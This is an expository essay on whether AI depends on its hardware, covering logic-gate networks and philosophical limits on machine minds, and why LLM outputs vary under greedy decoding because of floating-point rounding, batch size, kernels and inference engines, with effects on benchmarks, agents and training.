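In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Researchers had the central ideas by the 1980s, but deep networks became practical only when people began training them on graphics chips, which engineers had developed largely for video games. Those chips happened to be very good at the multiply-and-add steps that neural networks need.

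Hardware does influence AI in this way, but the same gates could still run a recurrent network, only more slowly. Designers can recover some of the lost depth without giving up parallel training. One way is to repeat a block of middle layers more often when the input is longer, as in the transformers studied in the 2025 work on depth. Another is written reasoning, which adds a forward pass for every token.

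### Networks made of gates

In most AI systems, training changes the weights but not the logic gates. Felix Petersen and colleagues trained the gates themselves in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022). Each gate receives two signals through connections chosen at random at the start, and training determines which of 16 types of gate it becomes. There are 16 types because a two-input truth table has four rows, each with an output of 0 or 1.

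Training makes small adjustments, but an ordinary logic gate can't change gradually from an AND to an XOR. To allow gradual changes, the researchers let signals take any value between 0 and 1 during training and replaced each gate with a formula. For example, AND becomes a × b and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab, which give the usual outputs when a and b are 0 or 1. Each gate starts as a weighted mixture of all 16 formulas, and training adjusts the weights. At the end, the software keeps the formula with the greatest weight and turns it back into an ordinary gate.

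They tested these networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and lorries. A network of about 5 million gates classified 62% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. In 2024, Petersen and colleagues reached 86.29% with 61 million gates by applying the same small group of gates to each part of the image. The best conventional networks are more accurate, at over 99%, but the gate networks are still a direct counterexample to the idea that something made of gates can contain only what its designers put there. No engineer chose the gates in the finished network, although anyone can write down the four-row truth table of each one.

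### Is a mind beyond any computer?

Some critics argue for a limit on all computers, whatever their parts. Such limits exist. For example, no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But logic gates don't cause this limit. For programs of any one length, the correct answers form a finite truth table, so some circuit of NAND gates gives all of them. Merrill and Sabharwal note that circuits can solve problems that no algorithm can if we allow an unrelated circuit for each input length. However, no single procedure can find the right circuit for every length.

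Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible for mathematical reasons. By AGI they mean AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or copes about as well with the problems that people face. They think that machines will never even match the general cognitive performance of crows. They claim that the only way to engineer AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves. The brain is a complex system, and they hold that nobody can build such a model for a complex system, and that AGI is therefore as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but argue that we can't use those laws to calculate what it will do.

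William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, disagrees with several of these steps in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He says that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that the task is impossible in practice with today's mathematics. To show that it is impossible in principle, they would have to rule out every kind of model anyone might invent. He also points out that a standard work on complex systems, which they cite, describes such systems as "algorithmic".

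Rapaport's other main objection is about how exactly AI has to copy the brain. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal procedure, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. He thinks most AI researchers want simulation. Discussing self-driving cars, Landgrebe and Smith say we need the reliability of a mathematical proof, which would be a guarantee over all inputs. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have that reliability either, and that a sensible test would compare the total number of serious accidents.

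A defender of the book could answer that we don't have even a usable approximate model of a complex system, so exactness isn't the issue. Even so, the claim that engineers must be able to predict a mind before they can build one looks weak. Landgrebe and Smith consider other routes to AGI and reject them, but the engineers who trained today's language models had no predictive model of a brain, or even of the finished system. They specified a network and a training procedure, and got abilities that they couldn't have written down as rules. Experiments, rather than the mathematics of complex systems, will have to settle whether this approach can lead to general intelligence.

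The physicist Roger Penrose makes a different argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statements. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so their understanding can't consist of following those rules, or any others that a computer could follow. He suggests that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can reproduce.

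The usual reply is that Gödel's statement is certain to be true only if the rules are consistent. If a person's reasoning followed an enormous set of rules, that person might have no way to check whether the rules were consistent, and so couldn't see that the statement was true. People also make mistakes and contradict themselves. Turing pointed out in 1950 that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. In *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of thinking is beyond computers, and that no such argument is as generally accepted as the proof about stopping programs. If Penrose were right, his conclusion would apply equally to a computer built from hydraulic valves.

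## Does the same input give the same output on real machines?

A chatbot set to a temperature of 0 often doesn't give the same reply every time a user sends the same message, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. This happens both on commercial services and with models that users run on their own machines. The differences usually come from rounding and from software that doesn't always add the same numbers in the same order, rather than from malfunctioning logic gates.

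### Why the order of addition matters

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, the exact result is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010. The machine rounds correctly both times, but (1000 + 4) + 4 and 1000 + (4 + 4) give different answers, so floating-point addition isn't associative.

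Real chips usually keep more digits than this, but they also add thousands of terms at a time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the program gets 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

Rounding therefore explains why doing the same calculation in two different orders can give different results, but not why a chip would use a different order the next time someone sends the same message.

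### Do parallel cores finish in a random order?

The usual explanation for differing outputs is timing. Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have many cores working at the same time. If each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition can vary from run to run. This operation, called an atomic add, does make results unrepeatable.

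Thinking Machines Lab tested this explanation by multiplying the same two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. The results were identical to the last bit, even though the calculation used floating-point numbers and many cores. A kernel, the low-level routine that carries out one operation on a chip, rarely needs atomic adds, because its programmers can give each core a whole sum, or split a sum between cores and combine the partial totals in a fixed order. According to the study, a language model's forward pass normally contains no atomic adds. A common kernel used in training to work out how to adjust the weights does use them.

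*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports this with a test on seven types of GPU. On each type, a model with 7 billion weights processed the same 1,134-token prompt ten times, and its internal numbers were exactly the same every time.

Repeated runs of the same prompt can produce different texts even with greedy decoding and only one request at a time. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found this in *BlockLock* when they ran a model on an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. At one token, a candidate's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest step the bfloat16 number format allows at that size, and this was enough to change which of two tokens ranked higher. The default attention kernel from one of Nvidia's libraries caused the differences, and repeated runs agreed exactly when the researchers turned it off.

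So a forward pass on fixed inputs normally gives the same output each time, and when it doesn't, replacing a kernel can fix it. These tests don't explain why the outputs of commercial services vary so much more.

### How other people's requests change a sum

A busy service groups requests into a batch and runs them through the model together, because this uses the chip much more efficiently than running them one at a time. New requests join and finished ones leave between tokens, so the batch size can change many times during a single reply.

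To see why this matters, we can follow one matrix multiplication. Each request contributes a row of numbers, and the chip multiplies that row by the weights and adds up the products, as in the artificial neuron. Suppose that a customer's row is 10, 2, 2, 2 and the matching weights are 100, 2, 2, 2. The products are 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and their exact total is 1012. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, describe how a kernel might add four such numbers on a chip with two cores:

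| Requests in the batch | How the kernel adds this customer's row | Result with three digits |
|---|---|---|
| One | One core adds 1000 + 4 and the other adds 4 + 4. The kernel then combines the two totals, 1000 and 8. | 1010 |
| Four | One core adds the whole row from left to right: 1000 + 4, then + 4, then + 4. | 1000 |

With a single request, one core would be idle unless the kernel split the sum. With four requests, there are enough rows to keep both cores busy, so splitting would only add work. It is sensible to split the sum only in the first case, but this means the customer's result changes from 1010 to 1000 when three other people are using the service.

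Real kernels involve the same kind of choice on a larger scale. They divide the output matrix into tiles and assign each tile to a core. A 1,024 by 1,024 output cut into 128 by 128 tiles gives only 64 tiles, while one version of the H100 has 114 cores. To avoid leaving 50 cores idle, a kernel can split each sum into parts, a method known as split-K, which changes the order in which the numbers are added. A kernel may also switch to a different matrix instruction when the batch is small, which can change the order too.

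Nvidia doesn't publish everything about how its main matrix library, cuBLAS, splits up sums, but Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, found a way to infer this from its results. They gave the library a sum that was all zeros except for a tiny number and a large number followed by its negative. If the large number is added to a subtotal that already contains the tiny one, the tiny number is lost to rounding and the result is zero. If the large pair falls in a separate part of the sum, it cancels there and the result is the tiny number. They moved the pair along a sum of 576 products and noted when the tiny number reappeared, which showed that cuBLAS had split the sum into three parts of 192.

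The contents of the other customers' messages don't enter the sum. The messages affect it only by changing the size of the batch that the machine processes. Thinking Machines Lab showed this by multiplying a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Some products in these sums were as large as a million, and the two results differed by up to 1,669. Rerunning the script on the same hardware and software should give exactly the same difference.

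The server as a whole can therefore be deterministic, because the same set of requests, grouped in the same way, gives the same replies. But each reply can also depend on other people's traffic, which the user can't see or control, so the same message sent twice may get different replies. Setting a seed doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only the random draws, as Hydari and Iqbal point out.

### One prompt, a thousand times

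A kernel is batch-invariant if the result for a request doesn't depend on which other requests the chip processes with it, or how many there are. The simplest way to achieve this is to use the same order of addition for every batch size. In the example above, the kernel could always split the row in two, and would then always get 1010.

Attention needs more care because the number of terms grows with the length of the text. A normal kernel might split 1,000 terms into four parts of 250 to keep four cores busy, and use a different number of parts when the chip has other work. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the parts, so 1,000 terms always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

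The company tested the result by giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, generating 1,000 tokens each time. With ordinary kernels, the model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

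This is strong evidence, at least for this model and software, that the original kernels caused the variation, because the prompt and greedy decoding stayed the same and only the kernels changed. If atomic adds had still been varying the results, the new kernels wouldn't have produced the same text every time.

Repeatable output also depends on the serving software, which may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse stored results from an earlier message that began with the same words. *Vosti* (2026) argues that repeatability has to hold across the whole system, since even perfect kernels give different results if the software around them supplies different inputs. A service that samples its replies must also tie the random numbers to the request rather than to its position in the batch. Otherwise, a request that moves to another position gets different random numbers.

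### What repeatability costs

Thinking Machines Lab timed a smaller model answering 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. Ordinary software took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42. The company said it hadn't put much effort into speed.

Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, soon adopted the method. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, argue that it is too slow. On their GPU, the batch-invariant matrix kernel ran at only 37% of the speed of Nvidia's standard one. They also object that the method slows requests that don't need repeatable answers. In one test, SGLang produced 931 tokens a second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to about 415 tokens a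 second.

Their alternative is to let the model write quickly first and check afterwards. It works like this for a request that needs a repeatable answer:

1. The model generates a run of tokens with ordinary fast kernels, in whatever batch happens to be running.
2. A second pass recalculates those tokens together. This pass always handles the same number of tokens, so its kernels always add in the same order.
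3. If the two versions agree, the software releases the tokens to the user.
4. If they disagree, it keeps the tokens before the disagreement, takes the second pass's choice at that point, and continues from there.

Even when the tokens agree, the software replaces the stored intermediate numbers with those from the checking pass, so that small differences can't build up. The method is practical because disagreements are rare and checking many tokens at once is much more efficient than generating them one by one. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, about 2% fewer than when no request was guaranteed a repeatable answer. When every request needed a repeatable answer, the software recalculated at most 11% of tokens on each of eight workloads.

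Another approach keeps the fast kernels but always runs them on inputs of the same shape. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad the batch to a fixed size with dummy requests while the model generates its reply. In their test with 32 requests, generating one token for each took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with padding. Qi and colleagues instead fix the batch size and the space reserved for each prompt. In groups of four requests, this added 5 to 7% to vLLM's time, while vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubled it. However, their method guarantees identical output only if the batch size stays the same.

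These comparisons come from researchers who were promoting their own methods, and they often measured batch-invariant kernels that nobody had fully optimised. The Chinese company DeepSeek optimised such kernels for an entire model with 1.6 trillion weights and used them in both training and operation, according to its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It replaced Nvidia's matrix library with its own and stopped using split-K in most cases. For attention, it wrote two kernels that add the numbers in the same order. One keeps each sequence on a single core, and the other spreads a sequence over several cores when some would otherwise be idle. DeepSeek also removed atomic adds from training by giving each core its own store for partial totals, which the software then adds up in a fixed order.

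DeepSeek says that its attention method adds negligible overhead and that its matrix multiplication matches or beats ordinary split-K in most major cases. These claims are about its own software, but there is also a theoretical reason why a fixed order needn't be slow. Adding eight numbers from left to right takes seven steps, each waiting for the one before. If cores working in parallel add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs until one is left, they need only three rounds. The pairing can stay the same however many cores share the work. Yang and colleagues built it into the compiler for Triton, a popular language for writing GPU kernels. In their tests, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10% of the speed they reached when the compiler could choose any order, and five of them ran faster.

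Kernels may not be batch-invariant unless programmers ask for it. Companies and researchers now use AI agents to write kernels, and usually judge the results on correctness and speed. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined 83 released AI-written kernels for which batch size was relevant and found that 19 weren't batch-invariant. One of these used the batch size to calculate how many parts to split a sum into. When the researchers added a check for batch invariance to three of the agents, the share of kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept about 92% of their average speed-up.

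### The same seed, a different picture

People who use image generators often save the seed, expecting it to reproduce the same picture. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested this with six models. They generated each picture alone and then again as part of a batch, usually of eight, using the same prompt and seed both times. They also repeated both runs exactly.

Every exact repeat gave an identical picture, down to the last bit. But with five of the six models, no picture from a batch was identical to the one generated alone. The table gives results for up to 100 prompts, with the models running in bfloat16. The similarity score compares the structure of two pictures, and 1 means they are the same.

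| Model | Batched pictures identical to the solo picture | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1 | All | 1.000 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | None | 0.999 |
| SDXL | None | 0.876 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | None | 0.875 |
| Emu3.5 | None | 0.598 |
| Janus-Pro-7B (greedy decoding) | None | 0.418 |

The two models with the lowest scores generate a picture token by token, as a language model generates text. Usually the batched picture was different but just as good. In some cases it was worse. For example, Qwen-Image got the digits on a scoreboard right when it generated the picture alone, but not when it generated the picture as part of a batch.

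The researchers also changed the other seven prompts and the target's position while keeping the batch size at eight. For each of four target pictures, all six versions from Janus-Pro were identical. This fits the explanation given for language models, that the output depends on the batch size but not on the content of the other requests, although the researchers didn't trace the differences to particular kernels.

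Batching can leave a generated picture unchanged, as it did with HiDream-O1, but that result depended on the number format. When the researchers switched the model to an 8-bit floating-point format, none of its batched pictures matched the unbatched ones, and the average similarity fell to 0.686.

### Other chips and other software versions

Most of these guarantees apply only to one setup. Zhao and colleagues explicitly exclude changes to the hardware, the kernel version, the number format, or how the operator divides the model among GPUs. Any of these changes can alter the arithmetic.

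In the test with seven types of GPU, two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 gave identical numbers because their matrix circuits are of the same generation. GPUs of different generations gave different numbers. Conde and colleagues found that moving Janus-Pro to a GPU of a different generation changed all 100 pictures, by about as much as batching did. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing a GPU's matrix arithmetic exactly on an ordinary processor, attributes such differences to hardware design. Each type of chip follows fixed rules, which vary between generations.

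Software updates can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues note that a GPU's driver sometimes produces the final machine code when a program loads, so a new driver can change the last bits of a result even if the program is unchanged. They also report that PyTorch, which many researchers use to build models, guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform.

Engineers can remove some of these differences too. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes kernels that always add numbers in the same order and use only operations whose rounding is set by an international standard. These kernels gave identical results for a model's main matrix multiplications on three generations of Nvidia GPU. Nobody has yet confirmed that the method works across manufacturers, whose chips and software both differ.

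A more radical solution is to avoid floating-point numbers. Adding whole numbers requires no rounding if the chip has enough bits to hold the total, so 1000 + 4 + 4 is 1008 in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) runs a language model this way and gets exactly the same token scores on two different families of processor. The paper doesn't claim that this method is faster than well-optimised floating-point software. *OPEN-1B* (2026) extends exact repetition to training. Its software lets people use Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple's chips to recheck any step of a model's main training run.

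### Is this a fact about gates?

Gates contribute to the variation because a chip has a limited number of them, so it can't store unlimited digits and has to round. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition, but it doesn't cause that order to vary. In most of the cases above, the order varies because programmers wrote kernels that adapt to the batch for speed. The same GPU that produced 80 different texts with one set of kernels should produce only one with another set.

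*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition "a tractable engineering problem" rather than a fundamental limit. The evidence supports this for a fixed model on fixed hardware and software, apart from occasional electrical faults. It is reasonable to expect exact repetition across hardware from different manufacturers too, but this has not been established. The work with whole numbers suggests that the logic gates do not prevent it.

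Running a model repeatably is still optional and has drawbacks, which many services have had little reason to accept. Gond and colleagues say that people mostly use repeatable modes for debugging and verification, and that some variation is welcome in creative work. A shop that wants to replay its chatbot's refund refusal from last Tuesday would therefore need to know how its provider runs the model. With batch-invariant kernels, the records that any replay requires should be enough on the same hardware and software. With ordinary kernels, the provider would also need a record of how the chip grouped requests at every token, which depends on how busy the service was while the chatbot wrote its reply.

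## How far can a tiny numerical difference change behaviour?

Changing the last digit of one stored number can completely change a chatbot's reply. Over thousands of replies, though, it usually has little effect on how often the model is right. During training, such a change can lead to a different model, because each adjustment to the weights depends on all the earlier ones.

### Voltages and stored digits

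Turing claimed that small errors in a discrete-state machine stay small. This is true of the voltages in a chip. Suppose a chip uses 0 volts for a 0 and 1 volt for a 1, and noise lowers a 1 to 0.9 volts. A NOT gate still treats 0.9 volts as a 1 and outputs a voltage very close to 0, so the error disappears. Electrical noise therefore doesn't build up from one step to the next unless it is large enough to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse.

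The claim can fail for the numbers the bits represent. Consider a program that repeatedly doubles a six-digit number and keeps only the last six digits. After 19 doublings, it reaches 800,000 if it started from 100,000, but 324,288 if it started from 100,001. The initial difference of 1 has grown to nearly half a million, even though the program involves no noise or rounding and every gate works correctly.

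Turing's claim holds for his wheel, because an error of one position at the start is still an error of one position a million steps later. For other machines, whether it holds depends on the program. A language model's program can turn a very small difference into a large one, because the software has to choose a single token at the end of each forward pass.

### How two tokens swap places

The bfloat16 format keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring values are 0.0625 apart, so a token's score can be 12 or 12.0625 but nothing in between. Suppose the top two tokens have these scores. If a kernel adds the same numbers in a different order, rounding may lower the higher score by one step and raise the other by one step. Greedy decoding then picks the token that used to be second, and every later token depends on that choice.

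*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. A model answered the same question on two set-ups, and the answers were identical until the main candidates for the next token were "know" and "have". On one set-up, "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%. On the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a gap of about 0.125 between the scores that the model converts into probabilities. In bfloat16, that gap is two rounding steps for scores between 8 and 16, and one step for scores between 16 and 32.

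A tiny numerical difference can change which token ranks first only when the leading candidates are close. If a token has probability p and its score changes by a small amount d, its probability changes by about p(1 − p)d. If the score changes by 0.0625, a probability of 50% moves by about 1.6 percentage points, while a probability of 99% moves by only about 0.06 points.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern in real models. They ran ten test questions 50 times each in batches with other questions, and recorded the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at each step until the texts diverged. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, mostly because they were close to zero. The large changes were in probabilities between about 10% and 90%. The scores varied by similar amounts whatever the probability, so the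 difference came from the step that converts scores into probabilities.

The results were similar for four models, three types of Nvidia GPU and one Huawei chip. They were also similar for four versions of Google's Gemma 3 model, which range from 270 million to 12 billion weights. At least in this range, making a model larger doesn't make it less sensitive to tiny numerical differences.

A tiny numerical difference is more likely to change a long reply, because a long reply contains more close choices between tokens. Suppose that one choice in 1,000 is close enough to flip. A reply of 200 tokens then has an 18% chance of containing at least one such choice, and a reply of 10,000 tokens is almost certain to contain one.

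### Effects on test scores

Yuan and colleagues measured the consequences in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Two were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Each model used greedy decoding to answer two sets of maths problems and three sets of programming problems on 12 set-ups. These covered every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests.

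The largest effect was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, in three number formats. The standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their average.

| | bfloat16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per number | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Gap between neighbouring values from 8 to 16 | 0.0625 | 0.0078 | 0.00000095 |
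| Standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Average standard deviation of answer length, in tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| Average position of the first differing token | 46 | 430 | No difference |

The best and worst set-ups must have differed by at least six correct answers out of 30, or 20 percentage points, because the 12 scores had a standard deviation of 9.15 points. People often describe this result as a swing of up to nine points, which understates the gap.

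However, the test is very small, and this model was the most extreme case. The two models that don't write a long chain of thought had standard deviations below 2 points on the same problems. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point in bfloat16, even though its texts differed between set-ups on 99.6% of the problems. The different texts usually received the same mark.

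Higher precision helps because it makes rounding errors smaller, so fewer pairs of tokens are close enough to swap. In FP32, 24% of the reasoning model's answers to the hardest programming problems still differed at some point, although the first difference came after about 5,800 tokens on average. FP32 also roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and is almost as repeatable.

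How batch size affects the amount of variation is less clear. Two studies found different effects, but they measured different things. Fu and colleagues changed the other questions in the batch and found that probabilities varied more in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues compared different GPU set-ups and found slightly less variation in larger batches.

### Differences between inference engines

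An inference engine is software that loads a trained model and generates text with it. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five popular engines against a standard reference program. They ran five models on one type of GPU, with greedy decoding and one request at a time.

The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.5% of a set of school maths problems with the reference program and 61.9% with an engine called Ollama. The main causes were hidden settings rather than rounding. Ollama added an extra marker at the start of the prompt and, by default, penalised repeated words, which makes it much harder for a model to work through a calculation. Removing the marker raised accuracy by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7.

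After the researchers matched such settings, numerical differences still changed some scores by up to about 3.5 points. For example, engines can save time by reusing stored results for the opening of a prompt, which changes the order of addition. When the researchers turned this off in a test of 198 difficult science questions, the same model got seven more right with Ollama and one fewer with another engine, llama.cpp. They found no numerical shortcut that consistently raised or lowered scores.

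Small differences built up across all the model's layers rather than starting in one. One engine, LMDeploy, had an additional problem with exact ties. The reference program always picks the tied token that comes first in the vocabulary, but LMDeploy let parallel threads race, so its choice could vary from run to run. When this rule was changed, the model gave seven fewer correct answers on the science questions, and there was little or no difference in other tests.

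Two methods can each be repeatable and still produce different results. Language models usually cache the intermediate numbers for earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them for every new token. With exact arithmetic, the cache would not affect the reply. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, found that in FP16 three models wrote different tokens with the cache on and off, because the two methods add numbers in different orders. They describe the divergence as deterministic.

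### From a word to an action

In a chat, a different token may change only the wording. For example, the answers about Richard Feynman first differed in how they named his birthplace. The consequences can be greater for an agent, a system that uses a model to choose actions, carries them out with tools such as databases, and feeds the results back to the model.

Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a loop. The model writes some text, the software interprets it as an action, the outside world returns an observation, and the observation becomes part of the input for the next round. They list six layers at which runs can differ. Applied to the shop's refund agent, these are:

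| Layer | What might differ between two runs |
|---|---|
| Choosing tokens | The random draw |
| Running the model | The scores, because of rounding or a new model version |
| Building the input | The policy documents or past messages that the software includes |
| Interpreting the output | Whether the software accepts an action, retries or gives up |
| Tools and environment | The order's status in a live database |
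| Business outcome | Whether the customer gets a refund |

Suppose two runs start with the same input, but rounding changes the scores slightly in one of them, and the model writes the command to escalate the case instead of the one to look up the order. The software then sends the case to a human instead of querying the database. The next round of that run therefore begins with a different observation, and nothing in the loop guarantees that the two runs will converge again.

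Two outputs can look almost the same but lead to quite different actions. In another of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, one database query selects customers whose status is "active" and another selects those whose status is "active" or "pending". The few extra tokens in the second query could add thousands of customers to a report.

An agent's software can also stop a difference from spreading. If the shop requires an order lookup before any escalation, both runs will look up the order first. Hydari and Iqbal recommend checking actions before the software executes them, especially when they affect money or customer records. Their examples are illustrations, and they didn't measure how often a rounding difference changes what an agent does. In a live system, other parts of the system may matter more. For example, someone could update the database between two runs, which a seed or a repeatable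 kernel can't prevent.

### Training from almost the same starting point

Training is also a long chain of steps, each using the weights left by the previous one. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested how sensitive this chain is. They changed one weight in a network's first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, then trained the network as before, with every other source of variation fixed.

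A tiny change to a starting weight made the finished network measurably different. The researchers expressed the effect as a condition number, the size of the change in the result divided by the size of the change in the starting weight. For accuracy, it was about 260 million. Training amplifies any change to a weight, which explains why very different sources of variation, such as changing the order of the training data or using kernels that don't give repeatable results, tend to have similar effects.

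In a later paper, *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Altıntaş, Kwok, Raffel and Rolnick describe an early chaotic phase of training in which extremely small changes reliably send otherwise identical runs towards different weights. The effect weakens rapidly as training goes on.

Different weights don't necessarily make a model better or worse. Yang and colleagues note in their summary of earlier research that a retrained model may get examples wrong that it used to get right. It may also correct some of its earlier mistakes, so its overall score can stay about the same.

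### When the trainer and the sampler disagree

In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from its own replies. The algorithm makes replies with high rewards more likely and replies with low rewards less likely. Companies usually use two programs for this. The sampler, a fast inference engine, writes the replies, and the trainer recalculates the probability of each token and adjusts the weights.

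Many algorithms divide the trainer's probability for a token by the sampler's to measure how much the model has changed since it wrote the reply. Before any update, the trainer and sampler have the same weights, so the ratio should be exactly 1. If their kernels add numbers in different orders, it might be 1.001. If the same error occurred in the same direction for 1,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole reply would be 1.001^1000, or about 2.7. Real errors partly cancel out, but the algorithm still counts rounding differences as changes in the model.

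In one experiment from its 2025 study of repeatable inference, Thinking Machines Lab found that the reward collapsed partway through training when the algorithm did not correct for small numerical differences between the sampler and the trainer. Training remained stable when the algorithm corrected for these differences or when the sampler and trainer produced identical bits.

Yang and colleagues describe another remedy, moving both programs from bfloat16 to FP16. FP16 can't represent numbers as large or as small, but its steps are eight times finer within its normal range, so the two programs' results differ less.

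These collapses affect the whole model, whereas a swapped token in an ordinary chat changes only one conversation. In reinforcement learning, the mismatch enters the calculation that adjusts the weights, and the model then generates the next batch of replies using the damaged weights.

### When a chip gets a result wrong

The gates work correctly in all these cases. Occasionally, gates malfunction and a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Possible causes include manufacturing defects and wear. Restoring voltages doesn't correct a wrong bit, because later gates restore the voltage for the wrong value. The resulting error can also be much larger than a rounding error, since the wrong bit may be in a number's exponent rather than its last digit.

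Such faults are rare on any one chip, but large training runs use thousands of chips for months. Google wrote in its 2023 report on the Gemini models that it could expect silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, six of which Meta attributed to silent data corruption. That is one every nine days, or roughly one per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

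These figures include only the errors that engineers noticed, so the true rate could be higher. The errors are also spread unevenly. *Cores That Don't Count*, a 2021 paper by Google engineers, reported a few faulty processor cores for every several thousand machines, and a faulty core can make mistakes repeatedly.

In their 2025 paper *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues compared models trained on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of such errors with models trained on healthy machines. Most of the errors changed the calculations only slightly, but some models still ended up with different weights, and in some cases the errors caused sudden jumps in the model's prediction error during training.

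### Individual replies or overall behaviour?

A rounding difference can change an individual reply under greedy decoding. We need many sampled replies from each set-up to find out whether the difference also changes how often a model behaves in a certain way.

Yuan and colleagues ran the same reasoning model on AIME with sampling instead of greedy decoding, and calculated its average accuracy on each of six set-ups. In bfloat16, the standard deviation between set-ups was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 runs and 0.4 points when they averaged 64. Averaging more runs wouldn't have shrunk the differences this much if some set-ups had made the model much better at maths.

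Random draws alone could explain the remaining variation. Sixty-four runs on 30 problems give 1,920 answers, and with that many, chance could produce a standard deviation of up to about 1.1 points in the success rate. Rounding seems to have acted much like a new set of random draws, changing individual answers but having no clear effect on the success rate.

Rounding probably shifts the underlying probabilities a little. If it raised the score for escalation in the toy refund example by 0.0625, the probability of escalation would rise from 0.202 to 0.212, and the shop could expect about 2,120 escalations in 10,000 identical cases instead of 2,020. Chance typically moves that count by only about 40 either way, so a careful observer could detect the change. But real cases vary, and rounding would raise some scores and lower others, so much of the effect should cancel.

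Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, suggest that such shifts are detectable in practice. They could reliably identify the inference engine, attention software and type of hardware from a model's replies, even when the model sampled its tokens. This would be difficult if every system produced replies with the same frequencies. But a shift large enough to identify a chip can still be too small for a customer to notice.

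Larger changes in overall behaviour usually have another cause. Pape and colleagues found that the share of harmful requests that got past one model's safeguards differed by 8.9 percentage points between inference engines. The engines also differed in their hidden settings, so we can't attribute all of this difference to rounding. A shop that has measured its chatbot's escalation rate can therefore expect a similar rate after moving to a different GPU, but it should measure again after changing its inference engine.

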